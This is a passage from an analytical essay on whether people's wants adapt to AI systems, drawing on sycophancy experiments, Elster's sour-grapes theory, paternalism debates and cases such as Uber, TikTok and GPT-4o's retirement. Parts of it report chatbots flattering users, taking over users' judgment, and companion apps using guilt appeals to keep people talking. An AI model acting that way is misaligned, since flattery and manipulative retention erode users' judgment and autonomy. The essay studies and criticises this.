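The method accounts for part of that fall in approval. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions largely by signs of regret, and someone who writes that they should have trusted their intuition is unlikely to press the thumbs-up button. They also compared different conversations, so the study doesn't show how the same users' opinions changed. Still, the difference between actions and beliefs makes sense. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message that the chatbot wrote may get an angry reply the same evening,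 but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never encounter anything that makes them reconsider. Many losses in a slow AI failure would be more like the false belief, so companies and regulators would learn little about them from people's approval.

Developers can also refuse to train on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into taking over the user's judgment, and let the preference model choose the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall. The preference model therefore didn't reduce the problem, but it didn't make it noticeably worse either, as training on thumbs-up ratings alone might have. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation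 of its models. It is uncertain how far other companies will go to reduce sycophancy, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

### Habit

People liked being agreed with long before there were chatbots, so a taste for an agreeable chatbot isn't yet an adapted preference. So far, companies have mostly fitted their products to people. The erosion argument also requires that using these products changes people, so that they want them more, or the alternatives less, than before. Habit is the most obvious way this could happen.

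Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he barely enjoys any more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots can separate liking from wanting. They altered the internal activity of an AI model to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table gives the results on scales from 0 to 100.

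| What participants rated | Warm versions compared with cold ones, on average | What happened over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | the warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference | no significant change in the difference |
| How well it seemed to understand them | 10.3 points higher | fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
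| How sad they were when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |

People enjoyed the warm chatbots less as the weeks went on but minded parting from them more. They also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. The increase in sadness about parting calls for some caution, because most of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and many people feel a little sad when any pleasant routine ends.

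The warm versions' lead shrank because people tired of the warm chatbots while those with the cold ones came to find them more engaging, at about the same rate. Within a month, people were getting used to whatever version they had, including a curt one that few would have chosen. This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to showing people adapting to what they are supplied, though on a very small scale.

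The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives weaker evidence that habit forms these preferences. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times. People with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral chatbot, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect appeared early and persisted, which looks more like an immediate liking than a growing habit. People in this trial felt better understood by the chatbot over time, whereas those in the British trial felt less understood. Both results could be right, because the trials used different models and agreeing with people isn't the same as being warm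 to them.

Chatbots may not be especially habit-forming either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But companies can strengthen the habit on purpose. The same overview describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics kept people engaged for longer.

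None of these trials lasted longer than a month, while the erosion argument is about changes over years. Habit may also do little to protect a product from regulation, because people who keep using something they enjoy less and less may welcome a rule that limits it. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans described themselves as addicted to their phones. Some of them might support a law on addictive design, though few would want to give up their phones. Habit therefore seems more likely to weaken demand for reversal than demand for regulation.

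### Loss of comparison

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with their social lives. Those with the affirming chatbot averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference was again about a fifth of a standard deviation. The lower satisfaction seemed to depend on how close the chatbot came to friends and family in making people feel understood. Friends and family scored 0.56 points higher than the neutral chatbot, but only 0.13 points higher than the affirming one.

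One explanation is that people had begun to judge their friends partly by comparison with the chatbot. After three weeks of effortless sympathy, a friend who sometimes disagrees and has to hear the whole story first can seem like hard work. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues planned the measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where flattery was most likely to matter, such as whether to end a friendship. But the result suggests how an alternative to AI could start to seem worse by comparison while it still exists.

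The rest of this mechanism is conjecture for AI. If enough patients find human doctors tiresome, clinics will hire fewer of them, and the standard by which people judge care can then slip from one generation to the next, as Pauly described for fish stocks. As the choices shrink, people would come to want whatever remains. Sharma and colleagues found that in roughly a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Their data can't show whether the user lost that support before or after turning to Claude.

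People who have never known a world without chatbots are still small children, so nobody can yet study them as adults. The division of Germany gives some idea of how fast people's wants adapt to a change of regime. From the end of the Second World War until 1990, East Germans lived under a state that took responsibility for most of their economic security, while West Germans lived in a market economy. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide for people in situations such as unemployment, illness and old age. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say the state, even after allowing for the fact that they were poorer. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

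The difference was also shrinking. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that East Germans' views would fully converge with West Germans' within one to two generations, or roughly 20 to 40 years. Some of this convergence comes from individuals changing their minds and some from older people dying as younger ones grow up.

This can be put into the model with the moving reference point. If full convergence means that nine tenths of the difference has disappeared, the adaptation rate a is between about 0.06 and 0.12 a year, slower than the 0.2 in the worked example and the rates inferred from Twitter posts about the weather. The longest possible time to spare would then be between one and just over two years, instead of eight months. A parliament that needs five years would still be too late, but a quick regulator with a bill ready might act in time.

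The comparison is loose. The surveys asked for views on the role of the state, which people may hold more firmly than their preferences about medical care. The estimate also extrapolates decades ahead from two surveys five years apart. East Germans had a richer neighbour to compare themselves with, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

In the German case, the communist regime was gone within a year, but the wants formed under it lasted for decades. Similarly, if a government withdrew the clinics' AI system, many patients would want it back for years, and their votes could undo the correction. People also tend to find reasons for whatever is in force, which could make reversal harder.

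This mechanism fails where people can still compare AI systems with the alternatives. Clinics in another country may keep their doctors, older relatives may talk about the doctors they had, and some people will pay for a human doctor as a luxury. AI systems would have to replace the alternatives almost everywhere before most people had nothing to compare them with.

### Culture

People can also learn what to expect of a doctor from other people and from stories, without ever visiting a clinic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that societies could lose control of their economies, cultures and states through many small steps in which AI replaces human participation. It notes that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. For example, it says that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

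If culture makes people's wants, something must have kept culture more or less good for people. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, an idea from the theory of cultural evolution. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. Variants that helped their hosts, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that had them did well. Harmful variants spread too, but the harm was limited because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

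AI could weaken both pressures. Once AI systems write stories, recommend them and discuss them, a variant can spread because AI systems handle it easily, whether or not it benefits people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered later models' training data. Other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

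They also expect people to move towards AI-made culture willingly. Few people get unlimited patience and affection from others, and AI systems can supply both. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems, staying away from them becomes lonelier. In the clinic example, patients might hear about illness mainly from AI companions and AI-written dramas in which the doctor is always an AI system. They would then want an AI doctor without anybody having persuaded them.

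This is a theoretical argument, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how far AI has changed anyone's wants. The old safeguards they describe against harmful culture also look weak. Bad customs can take centuries to make a community fail, so losing this check may make little difference within a few decades. The more important check is that people drop customs and entertainments that don't serve them, and they can keep doing so as long as they choose what to watch and whom to talk to. But the experiments on approval and habit suggest this check is unreliable, because people often choose what feels good in the moment. Kulveit and colleagues add that people can steer culture deliberately through schools, criticism and content moderation. They don't think a culture with many AI companions is obviously bad, but they think it would leave people less able to change course.

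They worry that AI will change culture too fast for societies to develop "antibodies", the shared wariness that people slowly learned towards things like spam and online radicalisation. The erosion argument, by contrast, is that slow change gives people time to get used to it. Both can be true if people take a few years to get used to a change but a few decades to learn to be wary of it. Change at a moderate speed would then be the worst, because it would be too gradual to alarm anyone and too quick for antibodies to form.

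### Users who say that chatbots make them more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation of why people want these systems. The researchers studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. In spring 2025 the participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. One man fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part he couldn't name. A flight attendant became a DJ. A father who had known nothing about support services for autistic children learned enough to judge the quality of the clinicians treating his son.

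How people used the chatbots seemed to depend more on these gains than on reliability. A business owner whom the study calls Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because it had earlier helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a cult. If reports like hers are accurate, at least some people want chatbots because they compared their lives before and after using them and judged the change an improvement. Their preferences wouldn't be adapted, and the second step of the erosion argument would fail for them.

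This evidence is limited because the gains are what users perceived, and Beacock and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, which funded the study, say that some of the gains may be illusory. The sample was also small and made up of early adopters. Participants with unstable lives reported the largest gains. One of them, Angela, had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends, and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She may have good reasons for wanting ChatGPT, but the want grew after the alternatives had gone, much as the argument from lost comparison would predict.

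Most of the participants were also sceptical about what AI would do to society, but this did not make them plan to use it less. They felt more capable in their own lives but generally not in relation to government, the labour market or the technology itself. A German actor said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." People can evidently worry about AI and still use it, so the number of satisfied users is weak evidence of what they would vote for.

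The same behaviour can get opposite labels in the two studies. When a user asks a chatbot to draft a difficult message and sends it unchanged, Sharma and colleagues may count this as potential for distorted action, while a participant in the study by Beacock and colleagues might say it finally let her say what she meant. Sharma and colleagues saw only the conversation, and Beacock and colleagues relied on users' accounts of their own lives. To find out which label was right, researchers would have to ask the user some months later, and perhaps also the person who received the message.

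## When an adapted want hides harm and when it reflects learning

Suppose researchers ask the user months later, and she says she is glad she let the chatbot write her message. The chatbot may have helped her say what she meant, or she may have got so used to letting a chatbot speak for her that she no longer minds what the message left out. The erosion argument applies only in the second case, where the harm remains after she has stopped objecting to it.

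### The fox and the grapes

The best-known account of such wants is the political theorist Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), which he developed into a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If public decisions should simply give people what they want, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he only stopped wanting them because he believed he could never get them. Elster asks why people's wants should determine what a society offers them when the available options may already have shaped those wants.

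He calls this process adaptive preference formation. Wanting what you can't have is unpleasant, and the mind can relieve the discomfort by dropping the want, without the person deciding to. Much of the essay distinguishes this process from others that look similar.

A preference can change because a person learns something. Elster's example is a farm worker who would rather stay in the countryside on low pay than move to the city. Suppose he has to move, and a few years later he prefers the city. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. To tell which, Elster asks what he would prefer if he went back to the farm. He would still prefer the city if he had learned something, but would return to his old preference if he had adapted. Elster admits that the test has exceptions, since some addictions are also irreversible and people sometimes reverse what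 they learned.

In manipulation, unlike adaptation, someone else shapes the want on purpose. Elster condemns manipulation as a violation of autonomy, but he doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content. He thinks subjects learn to be content with little because discontent is hard to live with, and the rulers merely benefit. AI companies don't fit neatly into either category, because a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval can change their wants without intending to or even knowing that it has.

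People can also change their wants deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. A patient at the clinics might decide to make the best of the AI system because he can't change it. Another might find himself saying that doctors were never much good. Elster expects the second attitude from adaptation, which tends to make people belittle what they can't have and hope for less than their circumstances require.

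Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster contrasts unconscious adaptation with conscious planning, but most people don't consciously choose to want food or sleep either, and nobody worries that this undermines their autonomy. Elster also contrasts drives with desires about one's own desires. Colburn replies with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who would rather not wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her wish to be rid of these desires, rather than the desires themselves, looks like the product of her upbringing.

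Colburn argues that adapted wants depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the want. The fox could hardly keep calling the grapes sour while admitting to himself that he does so because he can't reach them.

### Why contentment can't settle the question

Elster compares Britain before and after the Industrial Revolution to show what goes wrong when a society relies on wants alone. He supposes that the old society was the best one available by the wants people had then, but that industrial society is better by the wants they acquired later, and a richer industrial society would be better still. He also supposes that people were more satisfied overall before industrialization, because industrial life raised their wants faster than it could meet them.

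Ranking the options alone then gives no answer, because each society comes first under one set of wants. Adding up satisfaction favours staying in the old society. Elster rejects that conclusion, pointing out that nobody wants to solve social problems with huge doses of tranquillisers. He thinks a gain in autonomy can be worth some frustration.

The same difficulty could arise with the clinics. Patients prefer doctors before the AI system arrives, but ten years later they prefer the system. A legislature that follows current preferences would have kept the doctors at the start and would keep the system now. If the legislature adds up patients' satisfaction, it may count the change as progress, because patients who expect little are easy to satisfy.

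Elster's example also counts against nostalgia. He welcomed the new wants of industrial Britain, so a change isn't bad just because it leaves people wanting different things.

Elster mentions a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US army, that soldiers in the services with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion. One possible explanation is that soldiers with a real chance of promotion were no longer resigned to going without it. Complaints may therefore be an unreliable measure of harm. Few complaints about the clinics might mean that care is good, or that patients have given up on anything better. He concludes that ethics has to consider the history of a want, because the want alone doesn't show how it came about.

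### Adapting to a supply

Elster's fox stops wanting grapes because it can't reach them, but people who use AI systems get plenty of what the systems offer. Someone who has a patient listener at midnight has little frustration to escape. So Elster's mechanism can't explain most wants for AI, which must come mainly from the approval, habit and lost comparison described in the previous section. Other writers use the idea of adapted preferences more broadly. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats sour grapes as one of several forms of adaptation that leave people reporting more well-being than their circumstances warrant.

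Part of Elster's account still applies. His objection to relying on wants holds whenever the options shaped the wants, whether those options were scarce or plentiful. A new option also often makes an older one scarce. If clinics stop hiring doctors because patients are happy with the AI system, patients may stop wanting doctors because they can't see one, like the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach.

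A footnote in Elster's essay describes a case even closer to slow AI failure. It builds on an example from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a person accepts a series of changes, each an improvement by the wants he has at the time, until he is ruined. The version below multiplies Elster's numbers by eight and uses "company" and "privacy" as invented labels for Elster's two goods. The user always wants more of whichever good he has less of, and AI companies keep making him offers.

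| Stage | Company | Privacy | Why he accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 12 | |
| After the first offer | 6 | 4 | he was short of company |
| After the second offer | 2 | 6 | he was short of privacy |
| After the third offer | 3 | 2 | he was short of company |

After accepting two offers, he has half as much of both goods as he started with. Anyone who values both would say he is worse off, however they weigh one against the other. So a change can harm someone who welcomes it, and an outsider can recognize that harm without imposing a view of the good life.

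Elster adds that a very conservative person would refuse each step in the other direction. In going from the last row to the one above, this user would lose some company, which he now has most of. Elster considers such conservatism similar to adaptation, because people overvalue whatever is most abundant. But if someone offered to undo the last two changes at once, the user would get twice as much of both goods and have no reason to refuse. At least in this example, people would accept a larger reversal more readily than a small one.

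Real disputes are seldom so clear. The person in von Weizsäcker's example craves novelty, and Elster treats that craving as the opposite of sour grapes. Most AI services give people more of one thing and less of another, so someone has to weigh the gain against the loss.

### Three people who prefer an AI companion

Marta used to see a group of friends every week. Over a few years they moved away or stopped calling, and she began to spend her evenings talking to an AI companion. Now she says she prefers it, because her friends were always late and talked about themselves. Wanting the companion is reasonable, since it may be the best option she has. But her new low opinion of friendship looks like sour grapes. If an old friend moved in next door and Marta soon spent every evening there, that would show her preference had adapted to being without friends.

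It also matters why the friends drifted away. If they have AI companions of their own and no longer call, AI systems helped cause the loss. If they left for jobs elsewhere, Marta's companion only makes the loss easier to bear. A contented Marta won't ask the council for a place to meet people in either case, but rules on AI systems would address the cause only in the first.

Owen has friends and has used an AI companion for a year. He has gone a few months without his friends and a few months without the companion. He prefers the companion because he is anxious and finds it easier to think aloud without an audience. Elster would call this learning, and would give Owen's preference more weight than the preference of someone who has tried only one. Elster also argues that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows he is free not to, necessity can't have shaped the want.

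That rules out the fox's mistake, though Elster allows that other disreputable processes may still be at work. Like the people who preferred a flattering chatbot after a brief trial, Owen may be choosing what is comfortable, although his year's trial is much better evidence than their few minutes. His friends may also miss him, and his being well informed doesn't make up for that.

Lena is 25 and has talked to a companion app every day since she was 13. Colleagues invite her out, but she doesn't know how to keep a conversation going and panics when the other person pauses. She says she can't imagine doing without the app. Elster's tests don't work well here. Lena is free to delete the app in the sense that nobody stops her, but Elster leaves aside how that kind of freedom relates to real ability. Taking the app away wouldn't bring back an earlier preference, because she never had one, so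 by the reversibility test she might seem to have learned something. Colburn's test doesn't identify the problem either, since Lena knows why she depends on the app.

Lena has lost an ability, or never gained it, and we can say so without doubting her judgement. Withdrawing the companion could still hurt her badly, so it may be best for her to keep it now, even if she would have been better off growing up without it. A rule that covers only new users could protect her younger brother without taking away her companion.

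If many people in Lena's position said they wished they had started later, their regret would be evidence that the want hid a loss. Objective indicators, such as how many people have someone they could call in an emergency, might show a loss that nobody regrets.

### The charge of paternalism

A critic could say that all this is a polite way of telling people they don't know what is good for them. New technologies have always changed tastes, and older people have often called the change a decline. Kanwal and Tran (2026), who do worry about AI, provide some of the evidence in *Constructive Alignment*. They review decades of work showing that tools and media affect what people attend to and come to want, and cite surveys in which values shift from one generation to the next. Even asking people for their preferences can change the answer. The critic could conclude that if every technology shapes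 what people want, we shouldn't object to AI for doing the same.

Some philosophers defend adapted preferences. Someone who can't become a pianist may take up piano tuning and come to love it, and nothing seems wrong with her. On this view, many adapted wants are rational, and the person's own appraisal shows which ones are worth pursuing. If she still endorses the want after thinking it over, outsiders have no grounds to call it defective.

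The objection is strongest in the case of disability. Many disabled people say their lives are good, and others have been quick to explain this as adaptation. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues against treating their preferences this way. The explanation mostly convinces people who already believe a disabled life must be worse, and it gives them a reason to ignore the people who know most about what that life is like. Calling every contented chatbot user adapted repeats the mistake and makes the erosion argument impossible to refute.

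So the critic is right that adaptation alone doesn't show harm. Anyone who calls a welcomed change a failure needs a separate reason. For the clinics, the reason is that a late diagnosis is bad for patients however much they like the system. For AI companions the reason is more disputable, and for many AI services there may be none. The historical point that tastes have always changed is weaker, because some of those changes were bad. Smokers sincerely want to smoke, but health authorities treat that wish as something they may legitimately try to change.

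Relying on people's own appraisal of their wants is a sensible default, but Friedman's example shows that upbringing can shape the appraisal as well as the want. AI systems add a further difficulty, because a user who wonders whether she depends too much on her AI companion may well ask the companion, which could then influence her appraisal.

The philosopher Serene Khader took a middle position in a 2011 book on women's empowerment. She is suspicious only of wants that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to deliberate with the person instead of overruling them. Marta's low opinion of friendship would probably qualify, and Owen's preference wouldn't. Somebody still has to decide what basic flourishing includes, and people who agree that hunger and violence damage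 it may disagree about whether it requires having friends.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, avoids some of this by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to the person's own interests from preferences that are a poor guide to just policy. Begon thinks that neither kind is autonomous but that only the first is irrational. A regulator could therefore say that the clinics' patients are sensible to make the best of what they have, and still refuse to treat their contentment as a reason to let the doctors go.

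This seems the best reply to the charge because it criticizes the offer without questioning the patients' judgement. It works better for regulation than for reversal. Banning companions that use guilt to keep people talking takes nothing from Owen that he values, but banning all companions would override a preference he formed carefully. In a democracy, though, voters' wants guide policy even when they are a poor guide. If most patients are content, a regulator who insists on doctors may lose the next election even with the better argument.

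### Welfare when AI systems shape the wants they serve

Economists commonly infer people's welfare from their choices. If Owen pays for a companion each month, they would usually infer that he is better off with it than with anything else he could buy for the money. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that this inference becomes unreliable when the system that satisfies a want also helps to produce it. An AI system could become extremely good at satisfying wants that it has induced or narrowed. Ruan cites work by Perrier (2026) in which what a market outcome implies about welfare depends on what the AI systems in that market do. Owen's purchases could look the same whether a system carries out his instructions or manipulates the choices in front of him.

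Ruan proposes to value a system by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Some capabilities would have a minimum level, and no gain elsewhere could make up for falling below it. By this standard, Lena's missing ability counts against the companion even though she doesn't complain. Owen's companion might do well if it helps him think. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, and the paper contains no measurements of AI's effect on anybody's capabilities. It also leaves questions such as who counts and where the minimum levels lie to a legitimate decision procedure, so voters or their representatives would again decide the questions that adaptation affects.

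Kanwal and Tran model preferences as something an AI system changes whenever it acts, whereas designers usually try to match a system to the preferences people have. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments to being a certain kind of person, and values. They want designers to limit a system's influence so that, among other things, people are protected from manipulation and would, on reflection, endorse the changes to their preferences.

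Comparing the layers of a person's wants may reveal harm without an outsider's standard. If Lena wants the companion every evening but also wants to be someone who has friends, the conflict is between her own wants, and helping her with it is hardly paternalism. If ten more years with the companion wear away her wish for friends, the conflict that was evidence of harm disappears too. A designer who had recorded what she wanted at 25 could still see the change, but a company would then be keeping a record of her values and deciding which changes to allow. Critics of paternalism may object to that even more than to a law.

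## How adaptation protects what is already in place, both services and rules

Adapted preferences affect policy only when people act on them or politicians expect them to. Suppose a legislature wants to bring doctors back to the clinics. The bill can pass if the patients who now prefer the AI system do nothing, but it probably won't if they write letters and threaten to vote against its sponsors.

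### Customers as political allies

Political scientists usually describe two ways a company gets what it wants from a government. It can lobby and pay for campaigns, or it can rely on politicians' fear that it will move its investment and jobs elsewhere. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) adds a third, platform power, which very large firms such as Amazon, Google and Uber have when great numbers of people depend on them for goods, services or information. Politicians expect a rule that threatens such a service to cause trouble with voters, so they often don't propose it.

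Culpepper and Thelen compare these firms with older kinds of business. Electricity customers depend on their supplier but don't love it, so they want the state to keep it in check. Lego's customers love the company but don't depend on it. Platform firms' customers both like and depend on them, and tend to side with them against the state.

The alliance between customers and a company can break when customers find out that the company's interests conflict with their own. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the servers of large internet firms, and public anger helped produce a stronger European data protection law. The alliance can also break when people start to think as citizens instead of customers. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber owed its low prices to drivers who evaded tax. The country's largest union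 then paid for comic videos about a man who praises Uber until his colleagues, or his mother-in-law in a nursing home, point out what it does to the welfare state. The videos had over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument.

To protect a service, its customers also have to vote where it is regulated. Most Airbnb guests live outside the city they are visiting, and mayors have regulated Airbnb more than Uber.

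Platform power can exist without adapted preferences, since people may value a service for good reasons from the first day. Culpepper and Thelen say a firm's influence over what people want isn't what makes platforms special. But if wants adapt, platform power should grow over time, because people who once found a service merely convenient come to feel they can't do without it.

### Uber's riders in New York

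In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the City Council proposed to limit the growth of companies like Uber while the city studied their effects. The number of licensed black cars had grown from about 10,000 to more than 28,000 in 18 months, according to WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber*. Uber claimed that the limit would let it add only 201 cars in the next year, fewer than it was then adding in a week, according to Quartz.

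Uber had 2 million members in the city, and 25,000 more were joining each week (WNYC, *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race*, 2015). On 16 July the company added a "De Blasio's Uber" tab to its app that showed riders long waits or no cars at all. The tab also sent them to a petition (Los Angeles Times, *Uber mobilizes customers to channel its message*, 2015). Uber ran television advertisements and held rallies too. Six days after the tab appeared, the city dropped the cap for the time being and settled for a four-month study (Brasuell, *New York Won't Cap Number of Uber Drivers*, 2015).

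The evidence that voters punished the mayor is weak. Fortune (2015) reported that a Quinnipiac poll soon afterwards put his disapproval at 44%, up from 40% in May, with his approval unchanged at 44%. A change that small could be partly chance, and voters may have been unhappy about other things. But platform power works mainly through what politicians expect voters to do, and the city had already backed down.

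Uber lost three years later, when the Council passed a one-year freeze on new licences for ride-hailing vehicles, along with minimum pay for drivers. By then there were more than 100,000 such vehicles, and City & State reports that people increasingly blamed them for congestion. The city extended the cap in August 2019 and promised in its announcement, *Mayor de Blasio Puts Into Effect For-Hire Vehicle Cruising Cap* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2019), that its new rules would "preserve a valuable service for New Yorkers". Uber's riders had helped to delay regulation for three years while the fleet grew several times over, and the eventual rules left that fleet on the streets.

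It is less clear how much of this came from the riders. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes the politics of Uber as a contest between a challenger and the established taxi firms, in which customers have little independent voice and one side or the other speaks for them. On that view, July 2015 shows how quickly a company can organise people through an app, but is weak evidence of how strongly they felt. There is also no sign that riders' wants had adapted, since someone who likes a cheap car that comes quickly probably liked it on the first ride.

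### Support for banning TikTok

If people come to defend what they use, support for banning a service should fall as more people use it. The best series on this comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2023 whether the government should ban TikTok, a video app whose Chinese ownership worried many politicians. The table combines three Pew reports, *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (2024), *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) and *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026).

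| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure | Support among TikTok users | Support among non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 19% | 60% |
| July–August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% | 12% | 45% |

Most of the fall in support for a TikTok ban between 2023 and 2025 came from people who changed their minds without joining TikTok, which fits the erosion argument badly. The share of adults who use TikTok rose from 21% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, but by only four points between 2023 and 2025. Non-users were 41 points more likely than users to support a ban in 2023, so four points of new users would lower total support by less than two points, while the actual fall was sixteen points.

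Support for a TikTok ban had also dropped to 38% by autumn 2023, which is faster than most people's habits change. A more likely explanation is that alarm about national security faded. The share of Americans who saw TikTok as a security threat fell from 59% to 49% in two years. Politicians also changed their positions. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, opposed a ban in 2024, and support fell more among Republicans (from 60% to 39%) than among Democrats (from 43% to 30%). Support for a reversal can therefore fall even among people who would lose nothing by it, just because concern about the issue fades.

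Supporters of a ban were more concerned about data security and Chinese ownership than about how much time people spend on the app. In 2025, 83% of them gave data security as a major reason and 75% gave Chinese ownership, while 46% said that people spend too much time on it. In January 2026 the company moved its American operations into a new venture with mostly non-Chinese investors, which partly addressed the concern about ownership and left the app available to Americans.

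### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

A quicker and more emotional example involved an AI model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the menu. Users protested on Reddit and X, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

GPT-4o was an agreeable model, and a few months before the protest OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. The protest fits the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that affirmed them. But some users relied on the old model for their work, and GPT-5 performed badly on its first day because of a fault in the software that chose between its versions. The share of the protest that came from attachment is unknown.

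GPT-4o lasted about six more months in ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Nearly everyone else had moved to the newer models, partly because free users never got the choice and many subscribers presumably never looked for the option.

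In this case adaptation first worked against a withdrawal and then made it easy. Most people seem to have got used to GPT-5 as they had to GPT-4o. A government that wanted to withdraw a harmful AI system could learn from the second attempt, when OpenAI gave notice and people already had a substitute. The government's task would be harder, though, because OpenAI's users could move to another chatbot, while the clinics' patients would have to go back to something slower.

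### Wanting a service, paying to leave it and being trapped in it

People can defend or keep a service without having come to want it. A user may stay with a chatbot because leaving would mean losing years of saved conversations and learning a new tool. Economists call these switching costs. Her opinion of the chatbot may not have changed, and she would leave if someone moved her data for her.

People may also keep using a service because others do. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "product market trap" for cases where many people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, though they would prefer that it didn't exist. The researchers tested this idea with more than 1,000 American college students. Each student named a price for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers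 told students that a deal might be carried out at random and that they would be held to the price they had named.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only this student leaves | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The researchers also ask the other participants on campus to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including this student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

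The last row shows that the average user would pay to be rid of TikTok if the others left too, although the first row alone would suggest that students gain a lot from it. Preferences varied a lot, with 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferring that everyone leave. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more for this. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted everyone to leave why they stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. As a check, the researchers asked about map apps, and only 5% of students wanted a world without those.

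The study covered only students and a four-week break. An earlier version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that students thought the campus-wide Instagram break was only about 45% likely to happen. But those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief doesn't seem to have produced the result. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in an experiment on the proposed US TikTok ban. People valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok at once than if only they left.

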